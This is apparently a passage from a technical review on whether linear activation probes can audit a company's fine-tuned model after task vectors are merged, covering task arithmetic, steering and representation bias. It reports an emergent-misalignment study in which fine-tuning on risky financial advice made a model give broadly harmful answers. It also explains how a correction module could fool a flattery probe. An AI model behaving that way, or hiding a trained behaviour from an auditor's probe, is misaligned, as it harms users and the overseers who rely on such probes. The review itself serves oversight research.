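The derivation assumes that gradients and Hessians change little as the weights change. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, tested how long the useful directions in weight space stay the same. They trained a transformer with about 500,000 parameters on four tasks with digit sequences: copying, reversing, sorting and modular addition. Then they trained it on one task alone for 10,000 steps, until it had forgotten another. Up to 100 steps on the original mixture partly restored the lost skill. The weight change from those steps was therefore known to be useful, so they could check which small sets of directions contained it.

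For each exercise, gradients were computed on many batches of examples, and two to eight main directions covered most of their variation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the directions of two exercises was 0.11, compared with about 0.00006 for random directions. The directions of different exercises were therefore almost perpendicular, but they overlapped nearly 2,000 times as much as random directions would.

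Training on one exercise lowered accuracy on the worst-affected other exercise by between 0.56 and 0.95, even for pairs with an overlap below 0.10. The cross term allows for such losses even when overlap is low, but the experiment doesn't separate interactions from ordinary first-order damage over 10,000 steps.

The main directions also moved quickly. Their overlap with the directions at the start of recovery fell from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17 within 100 steps. When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko restricted every recovery step to those starting directions, accuracy reached only 0.10, compared with 0.30 without the restriction.

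The early steps of training predicted the total change much better than the initial gradients did. In six LoRA runs on the small language models DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2, the directions of the first ten recovery steps contained about 77% of the total change, while the main gradient directions at the start contained about 15%. Some overlap is unavoidable because the total change is the sum of all 50 steps, including those ten, but 50 equally long, perpendicular steps would have given only 20%. The later steps must therefore have largely followed the early directions. An auditor would need access to the company's training run to use this.

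They then compared ways of training GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on two tasks. Seven methods that trained on both tasks together reached average accuracies of 0.41 to 0.94 on the weaker task. Training on one task and then the other reached only 0 to 0.21. So over a whole training run, the second stage could erase almost everything the model learned in the first, a far larger effect than the small correction in the two-step formula.

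In their last experiment, they took a single gradient step on a task with true and false statements in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and averaged the resulting activation shift. They also built an ordinary steering vector by contrasting true and false statements. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 at layers 19 and 20. Adding the averaged shift to the unchanged model's activations raised accuracy by up to 10 points, an effect similar to the steering vector's.

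A cosine of 0.58 is high for vectors with hundreds of entries, but it means only about a third of the shift's squared length lies along the steering vector. A probe pointing along the steering vector would detect this change but miss most of its other effects. The agreement appeared at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and collapsed at 10⁻³, where the change was too large for the first-order approximation to hold.

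All of this evidence comes from small models, and the steering comparison covers only one model and one task. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that the low number of main gradient directions was hard to confirm in larger models. In a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the measurement looked the same as random noise. The drift also concerns directions in the weights, so it doesn't show that the activation direction for a behaviour moves equally fast, which would break a fixed probe.

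### What steering can copy

Because a gradient step partly matches a steering vector, the auditor might be able to build her probe on a steered copy of the model. Steering a model towards flattery takes less compute than fine-tuning it to flatter. If she added the shift that fine-tuning causes at a layer, computed separately for each input, the copy's activations at that layer would match the fine-tuned model's exactly. Adila and colleagues treat this shift as a theoretical ideal and study how closely simpler forms of steering can approximate it. These forms include fixed vectors and trained functions of the current activation.

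They begin with a small change inside a feed-forward layer built from gated units. Call the units' outputs m and the matrix that writes them back to the residual stream W_d, so that the layer outputs W_d m. Steering the layer's input by Δh changes m, and to first order the output changes by

W_d Δm

Fine-tuning the layer's weights can change W_d as well, which gives

W_d Δm + (ΔW_d) m

The extra term lets fine-tuning map existing features to new directions. Steering before the layer can't do this, because its effects must still pass through the old W_d, but steering after the layer can add the missing term. The Δm from steering may also differ from the Δm from fine-tuning, since a single shift Δh would have to reproduce the changes in both the gate and the other factor of every unit.

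Adila and colleagues recommend steering at the end of the whole block, after the layer's result has joined the residual stream. They prove how well linear steering there can imitate linear steering of the feed-forward output alone. The smallest possible squared error, relative to the size of the target, is

p₁ sin²θ₁ + p₂ sin²θ₂ + …

The target's variation across examples splits into separate patterns. Here pᵢ is pattern i's share of that variation, and θᵢ is the angle between pattern i and the patterns available in the block's output. If the feed-forward layer keeps similar examples similar, the angles are small and the imitation is good.

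One method can also express some functions that the other can't. For example, a block that computes x + ReLU(x) maps −1 to −1 and 2 to 4, but the desired outputs might be −2 and 6.

- Fine-tuning that rescales the ReLU's output can't change the result for −1, because the ReLU gives 0 there.
- Linear steering multiplies the whole sum by some factor. Doubling it gives the right answer for −1 but turns 4 into 8.
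- Halving the ReLU's weight and then doubling the sum gives −2 and 6.

The general proof has the same form. Fine-tuning the output weights doesn't change the x that bypasses the layer, and linear steering at the end of the block can't separate x from the features the layer added to it. The proof assumes the features stay fixed, so fine-tuning that also changes how the layer computes them might avoid the limit.

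In practice, trained linear steering at the end of every block came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning's accuracy on average, across six benchmarks and four models of one to eight billion parameters. A version that trained only a fixed vector for each layer, which is a purely common shift, fell short by 1.7 to 4.7 points. But these results measure only accuracy, and two models can give the same answers with quite different activations. Adila and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory is local and first-order. If the auditor builds a probe on a steered copy, she would have to test it on at least one fine-tuned model, because it may not have learned the same direction as a probe built on a fine-tuned copy.

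### A direction in activations has no simple copy in the weights

If an activation direction carries a behaviour, the same direction might also appear in the columns of the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tests this for emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to give bad advice in one area starts giving harmful answers in others.

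Nadaf ran the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers under two prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious speaker. The differences in activations gave up to four directions at each of three layers. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, removing these directions from its activations at every training step but not during evaluation. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

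In a separate experiment, Nadaf removed the same directions from the gradient updates to the matrices that write to the residual stream, rather than from the activations. With this filter, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% in a control run without it.

The first experiment trained all seven kinds of weight matrix in each layer, but the second trained only the two kinds that write to the stream, so Nadaf compares each with its own control and not with the other. The activation experiment also eliminated the reckless financial advice that the training was meant to teach, so it may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. The random directions may also have been a weak control, because they probably carried much less of the model's normal activity than the extracted ones.

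Even with those caveats, the first-order formula helps explain why the weight filter failed. Suppose a probe reads the first entry of a two-entry activation. Fine-tuning isn't allowed to write to that entry, so it changes layer 1 to add 1 to the second entry. Layer 2, which fine-tuning hasn't changed, already adds half of the second entry to the first. The first entry therefore rises by 0.5, although no weight update wrote to it.

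The counterpart of a probe direction w in weight space is Jᵀw, the gradient of the probe's score with respect to every weight. It includes all these indirect routes and differs from input to input. To first order, a task vector changes the score by its dot product with Jᵀw. Nadaf didn't compute this direction, so the experiment is evidence against copying w into the writing matrices, but it doesn't test whether a filter based on Jᵀw would work. Such a filter would have to be updated as J changes during training.

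In another run, Nadaf kept only the part of each update that lay along the copied directions, and 11.5% of answers were misaligned. Those directions can thus carry some of the behaviour, but training produces it equally well without them. In one fine-tuned model, subtracting the component along the copied directions after training didn't reduce misalignment either. That component made up only 0.3% of the squared size of the weight change. If an auditor found almost none of her probe direction in the company's task vector, she would have learned very little about the activations.

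Different fine-tuning runs can shift activations in the same direction. Nadaf compared three published model organisms, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme sports. Their activation shifts scored 0.90 on an index of agreement, against 0.11 for matched random changes. A probe built on one of them would probably respond to the others, and if a company's model had several such changes, they would mostly push the probe's score in the same direction.

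The effects don't add in size, even though they agree in direction. Nadaf also added the weight changes from four separate runs on bad data in different domains and measured how much this raised the probability of a set of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The merged model's increase was smaller than that of three of the four single-domain models. A single model trained on all four domains, with the same total amount of data, showed an increase of 128.2 nats (a unit of log-probability), compared with 115.6 for the merged model. But when Nadaf subtracted the change in the probability of well-behaved answers, the merged model's result was 9.2 nats higher than the jointly trained model's, so which model showed the larger effect depended on the measure.

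## Adding task vectors: when each change stays on its own inputs

Two changes can't interfere with each other on an input where only one has an effect. If terseness and refusal training had no effect on the auditor's test prompts, her flattery probe would work no matter how nonlinear the network is. Most research on this possibility uses image classifiers and grew out of two operations that Ilharco and colleagues introduced with the task vector.

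Task addition takes several models fine-tuned from the same starting point and adds their task vectors to the starting weights, each multiplied by a coefficient α:

θ = θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …

Adding task vectors aims to produce a single model that can do all the tasks. Task negation subtracts a scaled task vector from the pre-trained weights (θ₀ − ατ) to make the model forget one task and keep its other abilities. Ilharco and colleagues found they could raise or lower accuracy on one dataset largely independently of the others, which is surprising because two weight changes can easily interact.

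### Locality without linearity

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, turned this observation into a formal property. Let D_A and D_B be the inputs of tasks A and B, with no input in both sets, and let f(x; θ) be the model's output on input x with weights θ. The model has weight disentanglement if, for all coefficients in some range,

- f(x; θ₀ + α_Aτ_A + α_Bτ_B) = f(x; θ₀ + α_Aτ_A) on inputs from D_A
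- f(x; θ₀ + α_Aτ_A + α_Bτ_B) = f(x; θ₀ + α_Bτ_B) on inputs from D_B
- f(x; θ₀ + α_Aτ_A + α_Bτ_B) = f(x; θ₀) on all other inputs.

These equations restrict which inputs each task vector affects, but not how its effect depends on its coefficient. Suppose the weight changes for tasks A and B have sizes a and b. If a network outputs a² on A's inputs and b² on B's inputs, it is disentangled, because each change affects only its own task's inputs. It isn't linear in its weights, though, because doubling a quadruples the output on A's inputs. A network that outputs a + b on every input is linear but not disentangled, because b changes the output on A's inputs as much as a does.

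Disentangled changes add up at the output. On A's inputs, task vector B has no effect by itself, so the sum of the separate effects is A's effect, which is also the joint effect. Changes that add up aren't always disentangled, as the network with output a + b shows. Disentanglement also doesn't guarantee that a model performs well, since a classifier that gave every image the same label, whatever its weights, would satisfy all three equations.

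To measure how far a real classifier falls short, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined the disentanglement error:

ξ(α_A, α_B) = P_A + P_B

P_A is the share of A's test images on which the merged model and the model with only A's task vector predict different labels, and P_B is the same for B. The error ξ is their sum, so it runs from 0 to 2. If merging changes the label on 10% of A's images and 5% of B's, ξ is 0.15. Any change of label counts, even from wrong to right, but a change in the output that leaves the label the same doesn't.

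The error is zero by definition when both coefficients are zero, so a low error very close to the original weights is little evidence that each change stays on its own inputs. The error also has to stay low at coefficients large enough for the model to do the tasks. For pairs of image tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found a region of low error around the original weights, with much higher error once both coefficients exceeded 1. They found a similar region in T5-Base, a small language model, for film-review sentiment and question answering.

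### Testing the linear explanation

Earlier researchers had suggested that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the first-order approximation holds. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this in 2023 on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They fine-tuned its image encoder separately on eight datasets: car models, textures, scenes, satellite images, aerial photographs, traffic signs, handwritten digits and house numbers. They added all eight task vectors, scaled by a single coefficient between 0 and 1 that they chose using held-out data.

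For comparison, they put the same task vectors into a linearised model, which computes only the original output plus the first-order effect of the task vector, f(x; θ₀) + Jτ. Accuracy on single tasks fell substantially for CLIP models of every size they tried. This means fine-tuning had not stayed in the linear range, where both models would give the same outputs.

That didn't fully settle the question, because the nonlinear part of the network might help each model on its own task but play no role when the vectors are combined. So they also compared the merged models. In the table, absolute accuracy is the average over the eight tasks. Normalised accuracy divides the merged model's accuracy on each task by that of the corresponding single-task model, then averages the ratios. ViT-B/32 is a small version of CLIP and ViT-L/14 is a larger one.

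| Merged model | ViT-B/32 absolute (%) | ViT-B/32 normalised (%) | ViT-L/14 absolute (%) | ViT-L/14 normalised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No task vectors | 48.4 | – | 64.4 | – |
| Ordinary task vectors | 71.4 | 76.5 | 85.1 | 88.8 |
| Same vectors, linearised model | 57.1 | 81.9 | 75.2 | 90.0 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 76.5 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 93.5 |

Removing the nonlinear part lowered the merged ViT-B/32 model's accuracy by 14 points, even though each version used its own best coefficient. The purely linear account is therefore wrong for these models. But the 14-point drop doesn't measure interactions between tasks, because linearising a model also removes the nonlinear terms that contain only one task vector, and those terms don't stop changes from adding.

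The normalised figures measure interference better. The linearised model was worse at the tasks, but it lost a smaller share of its accuracy when the vectors were combined. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the linearised model directly, so that the task vectors would suit it. This recovered most of the lost single-task accuracy and produced the best merged model, although the linearised model takes two or three times as long to run.

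The differences were smaller in the larger model, ViT-L/14. Linearising the ordinary task vectors lowered accuracy by 10 points, compared with 14 in the smaller model, and ordinary fine-tuning kept 89% of its single-task accuracy, compared with 77%. A plausible explanation from the paper is that each weight has to change less when a model has more weights, which keeps the model closer to the linear range.

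Negation tests locality more directly, since subtracting a task vector should make the model worse at one task and leave it unchanged elsewhere. The researchers subtracted as much as they could while keeping at least 95% of the model's original accuracy on ImageNet, a general image dataset. For ViT-B/32, average accuracy on the target tasks fell from 48.4% to 24.0% with ordinary task vectors and to 10.9% with linearised fine-tuning.

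Linearised models also show that task vectors can affect each other's tasks even when their effects add exactly. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, repeated linearised fine-tuning on ViT-B/32 and added the eight task vectors at full strength (α = 1). The merged model kept 87.2% of single-task accuracy. In a linearised model, the vectors' effects on the image encoder's output add exactly, so the interaction term is zero. The missing 13% therefore comes entirely from the direct effects of the other seven vectors on each task's images.

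### Why full strength can be too much

Ordinary task vectors did far worse at full strength. In the same paper, adding all eight to ViT-B/32 with α = 1 lowered accuracy from the original model's 48.4% to 32.0%. With the best coefficient, the merged model reached 73.5%. For ViT-L/14, accuracy also fell at full strength, from the original model's 65.0% to 45.3%.

Part of the reason is that adding the task vectors at full strength moves the model farther from its original weights than any single fine-tuning run did. If eight task vectors have equal length and are perpendicular, their sum is √8 ≈ 2.8 times as long as any one of them. A shared coefficient of about 0.35 would bring the distance back to that of a single run, but it would also weaken every change.

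Interactions also grow faster than direct effects. The leading interaction scales with the product of the two task vectors' coefficients, so raising both from 0.5 to 1.5 multiplies it by nine but only triples the direct effects. This fits the rise in disentanglement error when the coefficients exceed 1, where each vector also moves the model past the point where its own training stopped.

The auditor usually can't choose these coefficients. If the company merged its model, it probably picked the values that gave the best behaviour, and those may weaken both the flattery shift that her probe has to detect and the disturbance from the other changes.

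### Accuracy as a test of fixed readouts

The image experiments are relevant to probes because CLIP assigns labels with a linear classifier. Its text encoder turns a caption for each class into a vector w_c, its image encoder turns the picture into a vector h, and CLIP picks the class with the highest w_c · h. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed the class vectors from standard captions and froze them. Fine-tuning and merging changed only the image encoder, so the same classifier was applied to the activations before and after the other seven changes were added.

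The merged accuracies therefore show how often a fixed linear readout survives. The correct class c beats a wrong class c′ as long as

(w_c − w_c′) · h > 0

which is the auditor's condition with w_c − w_c′ in place of w.

Normalised accuracy overstates how much of the gain from fine-tuning remains after merging, because the original model already labels many images correctly. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracies on ViT-B/32 of 48.4% before fine-tuning, 92.8% for the separate fine-tuned models and 73.5% for the merged model. The merged model kept 80% of the single-task accuracy, but only 25 of the 44 points that fine-tuning had added.

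CLIP's readouts differ from the auditor's probe in two important ways. CLIP's class vectors existed before fine-tuning, and training shaped the activations to fit them, whereas the auditor fits her probe afterwards to whatever shift flattery training caused. CLIP's readouts also compare classes within one model, so a disturbance that raises every class's score equally doesn't change which class scores highest. The same disturbance could make the auditor's verdict on the model as a whole wrong.

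Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues ran one experiment with readouts closer to hers. They started from an image model with no text encoder and trained a new classification layer for each task along with the rest of the network. They then froze these layers and merged everything else. With ordinary task vectors, the merged model reached 54.9% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for a CLIP model of the same size. It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the readouts, because the two models were also pretrained differently. The paper gives a normalised accuracy of 52.2% for this merge, which must be a mistake, because dividing 54.9% by an accuracy of at most 100% can't give a lower number.

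### Where locality might come from

Pretraining seems to be essential for adding task vectors. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialised copies of ViT-B/32, the single-task models averaged 48.5% accuracy. Adding their task vectors gave a merged model with 5.5%, compared with 5.3% for the untrained network, so the merged model kept almost nothing the single-task models had learned.

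In a linearised model, training on one image changes the output on another in proportion to the dot product of the two images' gradients with respect to the weights. The change learned from a task therefore stays on that task's images if their gradients have small dot products with those of other tasks' images, or if the contributions cancel. In a pretrained CLIP model fine-tuned on aerial photographs, the patterns that made up the learned change were much stronger on aerial photographs than on pictures of cars. Random networks showed this separation only weakly.

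In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose a deeper cause, which they call task-feature specialisation. They treat each column w_k of a layer's weight matrix as computing one feature, z_k, from the layer's input. A feature belongs to a task if changing z_k would change the model's output on that task's inputs. The model is specialised if no feature belongs to two tasks.

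They prove that specialisation leads to weight disentanglement when the first-order approximation holds. The effect of task B's vector on an input x from task A is then a sum over features:

Σ_k (τ_B)_k · ∇_k f(x)

Here (τ_B)_k is the change that training on B made to column k, and ∇_k f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to that column. If feature k belongs to B, it doesn't belong to A, so the gradient on A's input is zero. If feature k doesn't belong to B, column k had no gradient during training on B, so (τ_B)_k is zero. Every product in the sum is therefore zero.

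The proof is short because it relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that fine-tuning stays in the linear range, which the 2023 experiments ruled out for ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP. The second is that the features are strictly separate, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is rare in practice. Strictly separate features seem especially unlikely in a language model, because flattering replies and terse replies both depend on the features that produce ordinary sentences.

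By their argument, specialisation should also make columns of the original weights perpendicular when they serve different tasks. The angles between columns in a pretrained CLIP model do cluster around 90°. As with task vectors, this is weak evidence, because random directions would give similar angles. The argument also depends on normalisation layers removing correlations between a layer's inputs, but the kind usually used in transformers only rescales each vector.

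### Training changes to stay local

If pretraining doesn't separate the tasks well enough, the developer can try to separate them during fine-tuning. Researchers published at least three methods for this in 2026. The table compares each method with its own baseline on eight tasks, using ViT-B/32 and tuning the coefficient in every case.

| Method | Baseline | Absolute accuracy (%) | Normalised accuracy (%) |
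|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality penalty | Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.3 → 73.4 | 77.6 → 93.9 |
| Curvature penalty | Linearised fine-tuning | 78.8 → 86.0 | 89.9 → 97.8 |
| Curvature penalty | Attention layers only | 78.2 → 83.1 | 86.3 → 91.3 |
| Distillation with curvature penalty | Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.5 → 88.3 | 80.4 → 98.3 |

The orthogonality penalty comes from Liu and colleagues. For each layer's weight change ΔW, they add to the training loss a multiple of

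‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is smallest when the columns of ΔW are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. They argue that this limits the size of each task vector and also makes the vectors of different tasks nearly perpendicular. The second part of the argument treats the changes from two tasks as independent random draws, which is doubtful when the tasks are related. In their measurements, though, the cosine similarities between task vectors did fall.

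Its gain in normalised accuracy overstates the improvement. Dividing absolute by normalised accuracy suggests that the single-task models averaged about 91% without the penalty and about 78% with it, though this estimate is rough because normalised accuracy is an average of per-task ratios. So the merged model kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy partly because that accuracy was lower to begin with. For ViT-L/14, normalised accuracy reached 100.08%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as almost no interference. By the same calculation, the single-task models averaged about 88%, down from 94%. The improvement of 3 to 4 points in absolute accuracy is the safer measure.

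Porrello and colleagues penalise interference itself. In a linearised model, adding task B's vector shifts the final activations on an input from task A by α_B Jτ_B. Averaging the squared length of this shift over A's inputs gives

α_B² τ_BᵀG_Aτ_B

where G_A is the average of JᵀJ. Someone with access to A's data can compute G_A once and share it, and whoever trains on B can then keep this quantity small without ever seeing A's data. The full matrix would have as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so they use a standard approximation that stores two much smaller matrices per layer. Computing these for all eight image tasks, from 128 images each, took about four minutes.

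This penalty comes closest to protecting linear probes in general, because it keeps the shift short on A's inputs. If w has length 1, a shift can't move the score by more than its own length, so a short shift protects every linear probe on the final activations, not only the classifier for task A. After training with the penalty, the first-order shifts from each task vector were close to zero on images from other tasks. Negation also improved, with accuracy on the target tasks falling to 3.4%, compared with 9.3% for plain linearised fine-tuning.

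Porrello and colleagues derive the penalty for linearised models, so it is only approximate in an ordinary network. Using the penalty while training only the attention layers, which keeps the network closer to linear, still helped. But at full strength that model reached only 60.3%, compared with 85.8% for the linearised version.

Sommariva and colleagues wanted the benefits of linearised training in a model that runs at normal speed. For each task, they train a linearised teacher and an ordinary student network together. The student learns both to do the task and to match the teacher's final activations. At each training step, they scale both task vectors by the same random coefficient between 0.5 and 1 before comparing activations, so that the student learns to match the teacher across that range.

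Both models also receive a curvature penalty, which Sommariva and colleagues compute from a broad reference dataset instead of the other tasks, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which changes will be merged. The resulting vectors reached 88.3% accuracy both at full strength and with a tuned coefficient. With fourteen tasks, the method raised accuracy from 68.9% to 86.0%. Training takes three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and uses twice the memory.

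In their ablations, matching the teacher did the most to make activations respond linearly to weight changes, and the curvature penalty did the most to keep each change on its own inputs. Either one alone gave higher merged accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, but the curvature penalty alone came closer to the full method. Locality therefore seems to matter more than linearity for merged accuracy, as the 2023 definition would suggest.

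### When several changes share the same prompts

All these results rely on the tasks having separate inputs. That assumption is reasonable for traffic signs and handwritten digits, but not for the changes in the company's model. When a user asks the model what it thinks of his poem, flattery training and terseness training should both affect the reply.

If this prompt belongs to both changes, weight disentanglement requires the output with both to equal the output with flattery alone, and also the output with terseness alone, at every strength. When the strength of terseness is zero, the terseness-only model is the original model, so the flattery-only model must give the same output as the original. Flattery training therefore can't have had any effect on this prompt, and by the same argument, neither can terseness training. This makes weight disentanglement impossible for changes that are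 supposed to act on the same prompts.

The error measure has the same problem. If the merged model flatters the poet in one sentence where the flattery-only model used five, any comparison of their outputs would count a difference, even though the company wanted shorter flattery. The curvature penalty would be worse, because shrinking the terseness vector's shift on flattery prompts would also make those replies less terse.

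On shared prompts, the auditor only needs the terseness shift to have a small component along w. A developer who wanted to protect one probe could penalise the square of that component, (w · Jτ)², and leave the other directions unconstrained. The final layer's activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so this restriction might make terseness training only slightly less effective, unless short replies and flattering replies depend on the same direction.

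There is little evidence from language models fine-tuned on overlapping inputs. Sommariva and colleagues merged T5-Base models trained on six datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and their method raised accuracy from 78.2% to 82.4%. However, the datasets have similar correct answers as well as similar prompts, and changes that push the model toward the same answers are less likely to conflict.

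A preliminary experiment by Sommariva and colleagues comes closer to the company's case, because it combined two qualities that apply to practically any prompt. They preference-tuned one copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for helpfulness and another for verbosity, then added both task vectors and varied the strength of the second to make replies more concise. They measured how often the model preferred the better reply. Distilling from a linearised teacher, this time without the curvature penalty, balanced the two qualities better than ordinary task vectors did, and plain linearised training did slightly better still. But this trade-off doesn't show whether either change still looked the same in the activations.

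Even when changes are meant for separate inputs, ordinary fine-tuning of language models doesn't completely confine them to those inputs, as the traces of narrow fine-tuning on unrelated text showed. The auditor can therefore reduce the disturbance from refusal training by leaving medical questions out of her test, but she may not remove it. She can't avoid the effect of terseness training this way because every reply has a length, so she has to measure that effect on her probe directly.

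## Activations inside a merged model

To measure how terseness affects her probe, the auditor has to compare activations across models that are flattering, terse or both. Researchers who study model merging have made similar comparisons, and two of their results from 2024 seem to conflict. In one, a merged model's activations were close to the average of the separate models' activations. In the other, the merged model's activations differed systematically from those of every model that went into the merge.

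### Averaging weights roughly averages activations

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, studied pairs of models fine-tuned from the same original on different tasks. Call their weights θ_A and θ_B, and let α be any number between 0 and 1. The pair has cross-task linearity if, at every layer,

h(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ≈ αh(θ_A) + (1 − α)h(θ_B)

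The left side is what a single merged model computes. The right side comes from running both models separately and mixing their activations in the same proportions.

For each input and layer, Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the merged model's activation and the mixture of the two fine-tuned models' activations. They also checked that the two had about the same length. For comparison, they computed the cosine similarity between the two fine-tuned models' activations, because if those were nearly identical, any mixture of them would match too.

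The first experiments used two small image networks. One learned upright digits and then digits rotated by various angles, and the other learned five classes of photographs and then other classes. With α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the plotted cosines were close to 1 and clearly above the comparison values, and the length ratios clustered around 1. The paper has no table of these similarities, so it's hard to say how small the remaining differences were.

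The larger tests added task vectors instead of averaging weights. They used CLIP for all 28 pairs of the eight image tasks from the task arithmetic experiments, and T5-Base for 15 pairs of text tasks. The merged activations again stayed close to the mixture.

Averaging the activations of two fine-tuned models can also preserve both models' skills. Zhou and colleagues averaged the activations of two single-task CLIP models partway through the network, then passed the result through the original model's remaining layers. This worked well on both tasks, whereas activations from either model alone worked for only one. The later layers were not fine-tuned, so they acted as a fixed readout that could still use a weakened version of the change each fine-tuning made to the activations.

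### From averages to sums

The formula they tested for adding task vectors was

h(θ₀ + λτ_A + λτ_B) ≈ ½h(θ₀ + 2λτ_A) + ½h(θ₀ + 2λτ_B)

The comparison is between a model with both task vectors added at strength λ and two models with one task vector each, added at strength 2λ. Subtracting the original model's activations from each shows that the merged model's shift is half the sum of the two double-strength shifts. This equals the sum of the two separate shifts at strength λ only if doubling each task vector doubles the shift it causes.

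In a related test of this assumption, the original model's activations lay roughly halfway between those of a model with a task vector added and those of one with it subtracted. This is evidence against shifts that grow with the square of the task vector's coefficient, but shifts that grow with the cube would give the same result. Both tests used a coefficient of 0.4, so they don't cover task vectors at full strength.

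Cross-task linearity can hold exactly even when changes don't add. Suppose an activation equals u², and two fine-tuning runs each raise u from 1 to 2. The two models are identical, so averaging their weights gives exactly the average of their activations, 4. Adding both task vectors raises u to 3 and the activation from 1 to 9. That is a shift of 8, while the separate shifts of 3 sum to 6, so the interaction term is 2. An auditor should therefore be careful about applying cross-task linearity to similar changes, such as flattery and warmth.

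Extending cross-task linearity from pairs of models to larger groups is partly conjecture. Zhou and colleagues tested averages of several models directly, but only for models trained on the same task with different settings. For models trained on different tasks, they assume that cross-task linearity is transitive, so that if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. They infer this from the pairs they measured and use it to prove that a merged model's output splits into parts that each depend on one task vector.

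The two-weight network from the beginning shows that transitivity can fail. Its second activation is uv, which changes linearly as the weights move from the original (1, 1) to either the flattery-only weights (2, 1) or the terseness-only weights (1, 2). But halfway between flattery and terseness the activation is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, while the average of the two models' activations is 2. The two fine-tuned models are therefore each exactly linear with the original but not with each other. Assuming transitivity rules out, without testing, the kind of interaction the auditor is worried about.

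Zhou and colleagues' broadest conjecture is that, after pretraining, a network behaves roughly like a linear map from weights to activations. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that linearised CLIP models lose much of their accuracy. They reply that the linearity they propose is only approximate and doesn't require the first-order formula to describe fine-tuning. It is also possible that differences too small to notice in a cosine similarity changed many predicted labels.

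### Why the starting point matters

The small photograph network's merged activations came closer to the mixture when it had more pretraining, while the length of fine-tuning mattered less. In a similar network, the match also improved when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data, but similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference.

Zhou and colleagues also derived a limit on the mismatch for any single number the model computes. Apart from higher-order terms, it is at most

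½ α(1 − α) k |θ_A − θ_B|²

where k is the largest curvature at the original weights. Models that start from the same place and don't move far stay close together, which keeps this limit low. In a test on small image networks, the expression accounted for about 90% of the variation in the mismatch. Distance alone accounted for 84% and curvature alone for 78%. But the number they tested was the loss, and the models had trained on the same dataset, so this is only indirect support for the claim about activations across tasks.

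Merging can fail completely when the models were pretrained separately. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) mixed the weights of DistilGPT-2 with those of a model with the same architecture trained from scratch on different text. Every mixture failed at basic language modelling. One likely reason is that hidden units have no fixed order, so the unit in position 7 may have unrelated functions in the two models.

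The factor α(1 − α) is largest for an equal mixture, at 0.25, and falls to 0.09 when one model makes up nine-tenths of the mixture. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) describes a similar risk in merging language models of different designs. When the second model's share is small, the first model still dominates, but in a nearly equal mixture the gated units can amplify interference.

### Representation bias

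In *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared the merged model with each single-task model. They ran the task's test images through both models and measured the average absolute difference per entry between their final activations, just before the classifier. They call this distance "representation bias".

They merged models for the same eight image tasks, this time all at once. Bias was largest with weight averaging, smaller with task arithmetic, and smaller still with AdaMerging, which learns a separate coefficient for each task and layer from unlabelled test images. Accuracy on the small CLIP model improved in the same order. The table also includes Ties-Merging, which drops small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts before adding the rest.

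| Merging method | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 65.8 | 80.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 69.1 | 80.9 |
| Ties-Merging | 72.9 | 83.1 |
| AdaMerging | 80.1 | 86.1 |

The separate models averaged 90.5%, and a model trained on all the tasks together reached 88.9%.

The correction is a small module for each task, which estimates the bias from the merged model's activation h and subtracts it:

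h_corrected = h − W_up ReLU(W_down h)

The two matrices pass the activation through only 16 intermediate numbers. Yang and colleagues trained the matrices on unlabelled test images to bring the corrected activation close to the single-task model's. For task arithmetic on satellite images, this cut the bias from 0.30 to 0.13.

The same approach worked on BERT, an older language model, with five text-classification tasks. For averaged weights, it reduced the mean bias from 0.418 to 0.193 and raised accuracy from 55.8% to 74.3%, close to the 75.0% from joint training. But lower bias doesn't always mean higher accuracy. On Amazon reviews, task arithmetic had slightly more bias than weight averaging (0.362 against 0.349) but higher accuracy (48.4% against 45.0%).

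Training such a module for the auditor's probe, with her flattery-only copy as the target, would defeat her purpose. The module learns to make whatever model she is inspecting look like the flattering copy, so the probe could output "yes" for a model that never learned to flatter. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, already knew that each merge contained the task they were correcting for. Their accuracy tables don't include the original model with a correction module, so some of the improvement may come from what the modules themselves learned.

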